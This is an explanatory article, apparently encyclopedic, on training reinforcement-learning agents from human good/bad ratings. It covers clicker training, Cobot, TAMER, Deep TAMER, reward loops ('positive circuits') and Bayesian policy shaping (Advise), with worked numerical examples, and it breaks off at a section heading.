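# Learning from Categorical Human Ratings of an Agent's Behaviour

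## What a categorical rating of behaviour is

Learning from categorical human ratings is a way of training an artificial agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot. A person, called the trainer, watches what the agent does and rates that behaviour by choosing one option from a fixed set, such as good or bad, or a number from one to five. The agent uses these ratings to change how it acts. The trainer does not need to write code or be able to do the task. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer are probably the most familiar example.

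The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. A program usually computes that signal. Here a person supplies either the signal itself or information from which an algorithm must infer it, and researchers have disagreed for years about what that information is.

### States, actions and rewards

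A robot at a junction has to find its charging dock and can go left, forward or right. Going forward reaches the dock in two moves, and going right reaches it in three. Going left leads to a dead end, where the run stops. The junction is a state, which is a description of the robot's situation, and the three options are its actions. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule can be random. For example, the robot might go left half the time, forward a quarter of the time and right a quarter of the time.

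Suppose the task's program gives the agent 10 points for reaching the dock and nothing otherwise. A score like this, from a program rather than a person, is an environment reward. The return is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour, usually discounted by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every move of delay. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes the standard formal model, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function for the probability of each next state, a reward function and γ.

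The action value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With γ at 0.9, forward brings its 10 points on the second move and has a Q of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Right has 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and left has 0. Weighting these by how often the policy picks each action gives the value of the junction as a whole, V = 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 8.1 = 4.275. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average in that state:

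A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the robot improves until it goes forward nine times in ten and right once in ten, V rises to 8.91, and the advantages change with it.

| Action | Q | Advantage, early policy | Advantage, improved policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | −4.275 | −8.91 |
| forward | 9 | +4.725 | +0.09 |
| right | 8.1 | +3.825 | −0.81 |

The longer route on the right has the same value as before, but its advantage has fallen from well above zero to below zero. A trainer who rates turning right as good in the first hour and bad in the third may therefore be consistent.

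Many of the tasks where ratings are most useful have no environment reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) sets out the problem for such tasks. The agent sees a sequence of states and chooses actions. A trainer who understands the standard of performance occasionally sends a positive or negative signal about what the agent has just done. The agent cannot measure its performance by that standard, so it must find the best policy from this information alone.

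### Choices in a rating scheme

A categorical rating is a trainer's choice of one of K fixed levels for a single stretch of behaviour. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe a translation step between what the trainer does, such as pressing a button, and the number the agent learns from. They note that most machine learning work treats this step as trivial. Doing so is mostly harmless with two levels, because +1 for good and −1 for bad often works well enough. With five levels, scoring them 1 to 5 assumes that the first and second levels are as far apart as the fourth and fifth, although the trainer gave no such information.

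A trainer can rate a single action, a clip (a short recorded stretch of behaviour, rated as a whole) or an entire episode (a run of the task from start to finish). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), longer stretches give the trainer more context but make credit assignment (working out which of the agent's actions a rating refers to) harder. If the robot passes ten junctions and gets a single "bad" at the end, the rating may refer to any of the ten turns. Rating single actions avoids this problem but is tedious. One compromise the survey mentions is to have the trainer rate single steps, but to show them in batches from the same episode so that the trainer can see what surrounds each one.

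Rating schemes also differ in their number of levels. Two is the most common, and alternatives include five- and ten-point scales. The categories don't have to form a single scale from worst to best. In one scheme that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, the trainer can mark an action as ordinarily good or bad, or as the action that achieved the goal or failed it outright. The algorithm then assigns a number to each category.

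A trainer can also rate behaviour live, while the agent acts, or afterwards, from a recording. A live rating always comes after the action that prompted it, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out, and it may apply to one moment or a whole sequence. In Knox and Stone's experience, a trainer can label individual actions when they are several seconds apart, but not when several happen each second. A rating of a recording is tied to a particular clip, and the agent can keep learning while the trainer reviews it. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this the practical option. They doubt that people can stand in for a reward function live, because the agent would repeatedly have to wait for them and because people find it hard to produce consistent numbers on demand.

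When a trainer could have rated an action but didn't, the meaning of that silence depends on whether ratings are volunteered or requested. Metz and colleagues suggest that where ratings are voluntary, silence can amount to quiet agreement, but the trainer may equally have looked away or left. A thumbs-up that a chatbot user volunteers probably marks an unusually strong reaction.

Ratings differ from the other common ways of teaching an agent in what they ask of the person:

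- A demonstration shows the agent what to do, so the trainer must be able to perform the task, which rules out most people if the task is flying a helicopter.
- Advice names an action to take when some condition holds, so the trainer must know the remedy as well as the fault.
- A comparison tells the agent which of two behaviours is better, but not whether either of them is any good.

### From clickers to a virtual kitchen

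The idea came from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner put the term "shaping" into print in 1951, in a *Scientific American* article that also gave the first description of a clicker as a training signal. Shaping a behaviour means reinforcing closer and closer approximations to it. A patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, describes the clicker version. The trainer starts by clicking and then feeding the animal, about 20 to 50 times, until the click alone excites it. To teach a dog to spin clockwise, the trainer first clicks at the slightest turn of its head to the right, then only when its body starts to turn, and gives the treat for a full spin. The trainer adds the spoken command last.

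A head turn that earned a click at the start of the lesson therefore earns nothing by the end. The click marks progress beyond what the dog already does, much as an advantage does. The clicker's own contribution is less clear. *The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues) describes the evidence that the clicker works better than other rewards for teaching dogs something new as largely anecdotal.

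Roboticists borrowed the technique early. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several distinct tasks from one set of built-in behaviours through well-timed reinforcement. In *Robotic clicker training*, Kaplan, Oudeyer and Kubinyi (2002) applied the clicker method to AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog. In the patented version, the spoken word "good" replaces the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" replaces the treat. After "good", the robot uses a map of its repertoire to try behaviours close to the one it has just performed. After the pat or "Bravo", it stores the behaviour or the whole sequence. The inventors had first tried the simpler method of waiting for the robot to sit down on its own and then saying "sit", but with a large repertoire the wait was too long.

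Other groups trained simulated characters in the same way, including a virtual dog that learned sequences of actions and linked them to spoken cues. Knox and Stone object that neither the virtual dog project nor the clicker-trained AIBO project measured performance against an explicit standard. These projects showed that clicker training could be built into a machine, but not how well it worked or whether it would carry over to harder tasks.

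Cobot is much better documented. It was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count it among the first reinforcement learning systems with people in the loop. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* on five months of training, from May to October 2000. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as staying quiet, changing the subject, introducing two users to each other or starting a "roll call", a local word game. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. The community's usual playful gestures also counted, at a lower weight, with a hug as mild approval and a spank as mild disapproval. Feedback that arrived before Cobot's next action was credited to the current one, and the learning rule passed some of it back to earlier actions.

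Cobot took 63,123 actions in that time and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, or about one event for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 supplied 20 events or fewer, and the policies Cobot learned for most people stayed close to random choice. One user who liked roll calls supplied 594 events, and Cobot learned to choose a roll call for that user with probability 0.99.

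But the average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues do not think Cobot was getting worse. They suggest that LambdaMOO users, who prize novelty, tired of Cobot, and that users stopped rating it once they had got what they wanted. The two most prominent trainers both rated less often as the experiment went on, even as Cobot's behaviour came to match their tastes. If that explanation is right, a running total of ratings is a poor measure of success, even though Cobot's algorithm is designed to maximise it.

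Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, used ratings similarly in a virtual kitchen, and found that people also used the reward button to steer what the agent would do next. Their agent ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of Q for each state and action. At every step, the agent learned from R′ = R + F, where R is the environment reward and F is the human signal.

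Adding the two is easy, but someone has to decide how many points a "good" is worth. At the junction, forward is worth 9 and right is worth 8.1. If the trainer gives a +1 whenever the robot turns right and no rating when it goes forward, right comes to 9.1 and the robot learns to take the long way round. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the best-known kind of added signal that cannot change which policy is best. It has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a fixed score for each state and s′ is the state that follows s. The agent gains by moving to a high-scoring state but loses that gain when it leaves. A person pressing "good" and "bad" has no particular reason to produce numbers of that form.

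### One record, several readings

Without the environment reward, the robot can learn only from its trainer's nine ratings of what it did at the junction.

| Action | Rated good | Rated bad |
|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 3 |
| forward | 4 | 1 |
| right | 0 | 0 |

Going forward looks better than going left under any sensible interpretation of the ratings. What else the robot should conclude depends on which interpretation it uses.

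A learning agent can treat each rating as a label to predict. It then forecasts what the trainer would say about each action and picks the action with the best forecast, as in Knox and Stone's method, TAMER. Alternatively, it can treat ratings as evidence about which action is right, from a trainer who sometimes makes mistakes. Policy shaping takes this approach, which makes the amount of feedback matter. Eight "good" ratings and two "bad" ones for "forward" have the same average as four and one, but they are stronger evidence that "forward" is right.

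The robot can also treat a rating as a judgement relative to its current behaviour, in effect an estimate of the advantage, as the later method COACH does. The timing of each rating then matters, and the table omits it. If the trainer had rated "right" good under the early policy and bad under the improved one, both ratings would have been correct, and summing them to zero would discard that information.

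The empty row is a problem under every interpretation. The evidence favours neither verdict, so a predictor has to fill the row from a default or from similar states. The table also doesn't show whether the robot never turned right or turned right and received no rating.

Researchers still distinguish these readings. In the August 2026 survey, Bahrpeyma classifies TAMER as reward replacement, because the agent pursues predicted ratings instead of a task reward. Policy shaping and COACH are classed separately, as methods that guide learning without supplying a reward. Policy shaping acts on the policy, and COACH acts on the gradient, the direction in which learning adjusts the policy. None of them does what the kitchen agent did. Bahrpeyma counts 21 methods that add an adaptive signal to the environment reward, and none of those adapts through interaction with a trainer, though the survey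 covers only a selection of the literature.

Sources agree less on how to describe individual methods. Kaufmann and colleagues say TAMER treats ratings as samples of the optimal action value, meaning Q under the best possible policy. Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, call a rating a direct label on recent behaviour and see no need to sum future ratings. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a trainer who has already thought through where a robot's turn leads is reporting something like its Q, so the robot has no reason to sum future ratings as well.

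## Predicting the trainer's ratings and acting on the prediction

In TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the agent picks the action with the best predicted rating. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the method for the puzzle game Tetris. A year later they extended it to tasks in which actions come too quickly for a trainer to rate each one.

### The update rule

The trainer has two keys, one for good and one for bad. Each press becomes a number, h, which in the running example is +1 for good and −1 for bad. The agent keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), of the rating it expects for taking action a in state s. It then repeats four steps:

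1. It reads the rating h that has arrived since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action that the rating refers to.
3. It adjusts the model to shrink that error.
4. It computes Ĥ for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest value.

Knox and Stone used a linear model, Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a), where f(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the state and the action, and w is a list of weights. The adjustment is then

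w ← w + α × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × f(s, a)

where α, the step size, is a small constant. In Tetris, 22 numbers describe the board, including the height of each column and the number of holes. Knox and Stone represent a move by how it would change those numbers. A "bad" for a placement that creates a hole therefore lowers the forecast for other placements that would create one.

The robot's junction is simple enough for each action to have its own weight, so the rule becomes Ĥ ← Ĥ + α × (h − Ĥ). If α is 1/n, where n is the number of ratings the action has received so far, the forecast Ĥ is the average of those ratings.

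| Action | Good (+1) | Bad (−1) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| forward | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| right | 0 | 0 | 0 (starting value) |

A constant α gives recent ratings more weight, which Knox and Stone wanted because they expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. At α = 0.2, the forecast for "forward" ends at 0.27 if the single "bad" came last and at 0.51 if it came first. The robot goes forward in both cases. The forecasts only have to rank the actions in the same order as the trainer's ratings do.

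The robot never turns right again, because the forecast for "right" stays at 0. Knox and Stone found that always taking the action with the best forecast was enough in their tasks. A trainer who dislikes what the agent is doing can rate it bad until another action has a better forecast. But this only works if the trainer knows about the better option. If turning right were a shortcut the trainer had never noticed, the robot would not find it.

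The agent makes no update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have left, satisfied with the result. If the robot treated silence as a rating of 0, ten unrated trips forward at α = 0.2 would shrink the forecast from 0.6 to 0.06, and a robot that had learned its task would gradually unlearn it. But by skipping the update, the agent ignores whatever the trainer might have meant by staying silent.

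### Ratings that arrive late

A Tetris agent makes less than one move per second, so a trainer can rate each move. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses a key to rate one.

Knox and Stone assume that each rating is aimed at a single recent action, and they estimate how likely each action is to be the target from a probability distribution over the trainer's delay in responding. An action's share of the credit is the probability that the moment the trainer was rating fell during that action, and the shares add up to 1. For Mountain Car, they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, reasoning that people can't react in less than 0.2 seconds. If the trainer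 presses a key just as an action ends, the shares are as follows.

| When the action took place | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.375 |

The agent multiplies each action's predicted rating by that action's share of the credit, adds up the results and compares the total with the trainer's rating. It then adjusts the model, weighting each action's features by the same share. Some credit always goes to the wrong actions, but this problem is much smaller than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent that wins a long game has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit.

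### Results in Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five of them had a background in AI, and four had none in computer science. The trainers practised for two runs. Knox and Stone report the third run and compare its results with published scores for agents that learned from the game's own score.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average score | Games needed to reach it |
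|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned by far the fastest but stopped improving early. Most trainers had stopped giving ratings by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better. Knox and Stone suspect that the learning rule caused the early plateau, because other methods that make small updates with a constant step size have also done badly at Tetris. They add that a linear model may be able to describe an excellent policy but not a trainer's ratings.

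In Mountain Car, 19 people each trained a TAMER agent for three runs of 20 episodes, with the first run as practice. The baseline was Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns Q from the environment reward, with one version tuned for the first three episodes and another for all 20. On average, TAMER beat the three-episode version throughout. It beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two were about equal. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

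### Loops of praise

TAMER considers only the next rating, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. Most reinforcement learning agents instead maximise the return, which here would be the sum of all future ratings. Knox and Stone originally justified TAMER's choice by arguing that the trainer has already thought ahead. A more practical reason came from later experiments.

Suppose the trainer says "good" for each of the two forward moves to the dock, and says nothing if the robot backs up to the junction after the first. With γ at 0.99, docking gives a total of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, because the ratings stop when the run ends. Going forward one move, backing up and repeating this forever gives 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ and so on, which comes to about 50, so the robot never docks. In this example, the loop has the higher total whenever γ is above about 0.62. With γ at 0, the robot considers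 only the next predicted rating, which is +1 for moving forward and 0 for backing up, so it docks.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these loops "positive circuits" and attribute them to trainers' tendency to praise more than they criticise. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) used the predictions of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' models as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent. The agent had 4,000 episodes to learn, with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, it performed as badly as possible with all 19 models, never getting the car to the top within the 400 steps allowed. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 models. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

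Those trainers had been rating a short-sighted agent, and they might have rated a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which online participants trained a simulated robot to cross a 30-square maze, with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as γ rose. Significantly more agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 0 than at 0.9 or at 1. Ratings from 35 of the 42 trainers led the agent to learn at least one loop with a positive total. Some trainers did adapt, and at the two highest values of γ most punished more than they praised. One participant in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

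Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, studied the same problem from the trainer's side. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Each participant saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a continuous scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's responses along a six-move loop that follows the path and returns through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. This was not because participants thought dogs were indifferent to future praise, since 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

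Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to tell a learner which actions are correct, and don't expect the learner to collect them. An agent that looks only at the next rating suits this kind of teaching, but it doesn't suit how everyone in the experiment taught. Seventeen participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while another 17 rewarded any move that kept the dog on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. A TAMER agent trained by the second group would predict equal rewards for walking in either direction, so it wouldn't learn to prefer walking towards the house.

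In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog seemed to improve, walked perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. Twenty-four people still gave the loop a positive total, and the average was +0.67. People had praised correct steps less as the days went on, which suggests that some were weaning the dog off rewards. The dog's moves were scripted, so nobody saw it exploit the praise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues later had people train algorithms that did respond to their ratings, and again found a strong bias towards using ratings as signals.

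An agent can also avoid the loops without being short-sighted. Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with 107 participants, but this time the robot reappeared at the start when it reached the goal, and the ratings continued. Reaching the goal therefore no longer ended the praise, and success was about equally high at every γ below 1.

The far-sighted agents also learned more about the task, including where they were supposed to end up, while short-sighted agents learned only what to do in each square. Of the 19 agents that had mastered the task at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off the shortest route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route just before the goal, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0.

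This success depended on an algorithm that recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, which is possible with 30 squares but not in a large task. A version that planned only from the robot's current position took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the full algorithm. So in 2014, far-sighted learning from ratings worked only in small tasks that had no ending.

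### Deep TAMER

TAMER's linear model needs a person to choose the numbers that describe each state. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced this model with a neural network that learns from a video game's pixels, but kept the rule of choosing the action with the highest predicted rating. They tested it on Atari Bowling, in which the player positions the bowler, releases the ball and can curve it once on its way to the pins.

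A network with this many weights would normally need far more ratings than one person can give. Part of the solution was to train the first half of the network in advance, without any ratings, to compress the two latest screens from 51,200 values to 100. The agent also stored every rating and learned from it repeatedly. Trainers gave a rating about every 25 steps, but the agent updated its model from the stored ratings every 10 steps and whenever a new one arrived.

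Warnell and colleagues also changed how the agent learns from a late rating. The original TAMER compares the rating with the combined forecast for all the actions that might have prompted it. Deep TAMER compares it with each action's forecast separately, using the loss

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is now the weight of that action, meaning the probability that the rating was aimed at it. Suppose a "good" might refer to either of two actions, with equal probability, and their forecasts are 2 and 0. The combined forecast is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, which matches the rating, so the original TAMER learns nothing. Deep TAMER moves both forecasts towards 1. Warnell and colleagues believed that this better reflects how people rate, but they did not test the change on its own.

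Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents for 15 minutes each, after a 10-minute practice session. The average agent overtook the average trainer's own score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. All nine agents at least matched the person who trained them, and six did better. Nine other people used the original TAMER with the same pixel input, and their agents learned nothing useful, probably because a linear model cannot handle raw images. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms also failed in the same 15 minutes. Published agents of that kind had scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270, even after days of training.

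Bowling suits this kind of training because it is easier to judge than to play. Deep TAMER also beat the best earlier method for the game, which learned from human demonstrations. But Bowling was the only game tested, and the result depended on the delay assumed between an action and its rating. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered, so the main experiment spread each rating evenly over roughly the previous four seconds. Agents did worse when eight people trained them using a delay curve that Knox and Stone had suggested, which gives very little weight to anything more than two seconds old. A designer therefore has to know how long people wait before rating in a particular task, and a reaction time measured in the laboratory may be a poor guide.

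### Combining ratings with an environment reward

When a task has its own score, ratings can give the agent a fast start and the score can correct the trainer's mistakes. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of doing this in Mountain Car. In each, Sarsa(λ) learned from the environment reward with the help of a TAMER model that a person had already finished training. They used two of the 19 trainers' models, the best and one of average quality, and ran every combination at least 30 times for 500 episodes.

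| How the agent uses the predicted rating Ĥ | Total reward compared with Sarsa(λ) alone |
|---|---|
| Adds it to Q when choosing an action, with fading weight | Best of the eight |
| Lets TAMER choose the action, with fading probability | Second best |
| Adds it to the environment reward, with fading weight | Better |
| Adds it to Q everywhere, with constant weight | Better |
| Starts Q off as a copy of it | Small, inconsistent gain |
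| Turns it into a score for each state, used as a shaping reward | Little effect |
| Offers TAMER's choice as an extra action | Better with the best model, much worse with the average one |
| Adds it to the inputs from which Q is computed | Worse |

These results are for agents whose Q values started low. When Q values start too high, each action's value falls as the agent tries it, so steering the agent towards good actions makes those actions look worse than untried ones.

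The junction example shows why the best method works. Adding the trainer's +1 for turning right to the environment reward sent the robot the long way round. The best method instead leaves the robot's estimates of Q alone and chooses actions by Q + weight × Ĥ. Q is 0.9 higher for going forward than for turning right. If the weight starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% per episode, as in Knox and Stone's experiments, it falls below 0.9 after six episodes. From then on the robot goes forward, provided its estimates of Q are accurate.

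The shaping reward in the table, a kind that cannot change which policy is best, barely helped. Knox and Stone suggest that an agent can learn from ratings mostly which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better. They also point out that people who had trained a TAMER agent may have adapted their ratings to it.

The best combinations ended up performing better than Sarsa(λ), even when Sarsa(λ) had twice as many episodes, so the ratings did more than speed up learning. However, the evidence comes from one simple task and two trainers, and the results for methods with an adjustable setting use whichever of four to six values worked best.

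### What later versions kept

All of these successors kept the learned model of the trainer's ratings and the practice of spreading each rating over recent actions, but only some kept the rule about silence. In the version of TAMER that Knox and Stone used in the maze, every action starts with a label of 0, and any ratings that follow add to it. The model learns from every action, rated or not, so silence moves its predictions towards 0. Deep TAMER kept the older rule and ignores any action that isn't followed by a rating within about four seconds.

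Researchers who learn a reward function from ratings of whole clips also use a predictive model of the trainer, but they usually have the agent maximise the sum of the model's predictions over time. TAMER and Deep TAMER are still justified mainly by experiments, and Bahrpeyma's 2026 review, which grades methods by the strength of their theoretical guarantees, puts both in its lowest class.

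## Ratings and silence as evidence about the right action

TAMER and its successors learn to predict the trainer's ratings. An agent can instead treat ratings as evidence about which action is right, which it cannot observe. It then has to work out what the trainer meant by a rating such as "good", while allowing for mistakes.

Ho and colleagues found that people tend to give rewards and punishments as messages of this kind. People also seem to interpret punishment this way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

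An agent that treats ratings as evidence about the right action, rather than as reward, has no incentive to walk in loops to collect praise. Its designer also doesn't have to choose a numerical value for a "good" rating. But the agent needs an estimate of how reliable the trainer is.

### From ratings to a probability

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduces an algorithm called Advise, which is based on this idea. Advise describes the trainer with a single number, C, the probability that a rating is correct. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right action and that errors occur between what the trainer intends and what the agent receives, for example when the trainer's finger slips.

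Take an action with g good ratings and b bad ones. If the action is right, every "good" is correct and every "bad" is a mistake, so the probability of this record is proportional to C^g × (1 − C)^b. If the action is wrong, the probability is proportional to C^b × (1 − C)^g. Advise treats the two possibilities as equally likely before any ratings arrive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

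P(right) = C^g (1 − C)^b / [C^g (1 − C)^b + C^b (1 − C)^g]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^b (1 − C)^b leaves only the difference between the two counts, d = g − b:

P(right) = C^d / [C^d + (1 − C)^d]

Each extra "good" multiplies the odds that the action is right by C / (1 − C), which is 4 for a trainer who is correct 80% of the time. The robot's record at the junction then looks like this.

| Action | Good | Bad | d | Odds that it is right | Probability |
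|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 to 16 | 0.06 |
| forward | 4 | 1 | 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.98 |
| right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |

Eight "good" ratings and two "bad" ones for going forward would raise the odds to 4,096 to 1. But the formula gives 53 good ratings and 50 bad ones the same weight as three good ones and no bad ones. A nearly even record suggests that the trainer is guessing, which the formula cannot account for because C is fixed in advance.

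The 0.5 for turning right comes from judging each action separately, which allows several actions to be right at once. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues made the stronger assumption that the trainer has one right action in mind for each state. A "good" for going forward then also counts against the alternatives:

P(a is the right action) ∝ C^(d for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of d for the other actions)

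The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. At the junction, the rescaled values are 0.984 for forward, 0.015 for right and 0.001 for left. The robot has learned something about turning right without receiving any rating for it. The drawback is that the robot would treat praise for one route as criticism of the other even if the two were equally good.

### Adding the environment reward

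Advise works alongside an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. The agent repeatedly draws a value from each distribution and counts how often each action has the highest value. This gives the probability that the action is best, based on the environment reward alone. The agent multiplies that by the probability from the ratings and rescales the results.

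For example, the robot may have stumbled on the longer route first, so that its own experience favours turning right.

| Action | From environment reward | From ratings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.1 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| forward | 0.3 | 0.984 | 0.97 |
| right | 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

Knox and Stone's best method for combining the two sources needed a weight that decreased on a schedule. Here the balance shifts by itself, because the probabilities from the environment reward become more extreme as the robot gains experience. If a mistaken trainer had put "right" three ratings ahead of "forward", the robot would overrule the trainer once its own experience favoured "forward" by more than 64 to 1.

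### Rare and wrong ratings in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5×5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4×4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. A scripted trainer, or oracle, rated the agent's actions using a list of best actions that a person had written beforehand. This let the researchers control how often ratings arrived and how often they were correct.

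They compared Advise with three methods that turn each rating into points: Knox and Stone's two best methods and the older practice of adding ratings to the environment reward. In the table, 0 is the score of an agent that learned without ratings, and the other figures are gains or losses as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. Each figure is an average over 500 runs of 300 games.

| Ratings | Game | Advise | Added to Q when choosing | Ratings sometimes choose the action | Added to environment reward |
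|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% of actions, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
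| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Advise did best in six of the eight cases and never did noticeably worse than the agent without ratings. Its biggest advantage over the other methods came when ratings were barely more accurate than chance. At C = 0.55, each extra "good" multiplies the odds that an action is right by only 1.2, so the agent relies mostly on its own experience.

The comparison somewhat favoured Advise, which received the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect ratings. Griffith and colleagues therefore varied the number of points per rating for the method that adds them to Q. In Pac-Man, 1,000 points helped when 80% of the ratings were correct but made performance much worse at 55%, where the best number was zero. So a designer who uses points also needs to know the trainer's accuracy, and then has to find the right number of points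 for it by trial and error. Those settings also did not carry over to a larger game. On a 6×6 Frogger board with 33,360 states, the three other methods had almost no effect, while Advise still helped.

Advise can also run with a wrong estimate of C. When 80% of the ratings were correct, an estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the information in them. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can leave the agent stuck with a bad policy when ratings are rare.

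### Do the ratings become values after all?

In the reviews of *Policy Shaping* published by the machine learning conference NIPS, one referee objected that Advise converts ratings into values despite claiming not to, because d is a number computed by counting labels. Griffith and colleagues replied that d is a value only in the sense that it is used to estimate how likely an action is to be right. It is not a utility, and it does not change the values inside the reinforcement learning algorithm.

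The algebra partly supports the referee. Many agents choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Multiplying e^(Q/τ) by (C / (1 − C))^d has the same effect as adding d × τ × ln(C / (1 − C)) to Q just before the agent chooses. With C at 0.8 and τ at 1.5, one "good" adds about 2.1 points to Q. Adding points this way is very close to Knox and Stone's best method, and Griffith and colleagues say the two are similar in principle. Advise adds a way to derive the number of points from the trainer's accuracy, which one can measure.

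The same calculation shows that the choice of learning algorithm matters. If τ stays fixed, the 2.1 points never shrink, so one mistaken "good" for turning right would outweigh forward's lead of 0.9 however much experience the robot gathered. Bayesian Q-learning avoids this because its probabilities sharpen over time.

Another referee worried about trainers whose ratings are deliberately inconsistent, such as animal trainers who use shaping and stop rewarding the early steps. Advise would treat the withdrawn rewards as noise or missing data. Griffith and colleagues answered that early ratings only steer exploration, and that the agent learns the final behaviour from the environment reward. That answer does not apply to tasks without an environment reward.

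### Learning how far to trust a trainer

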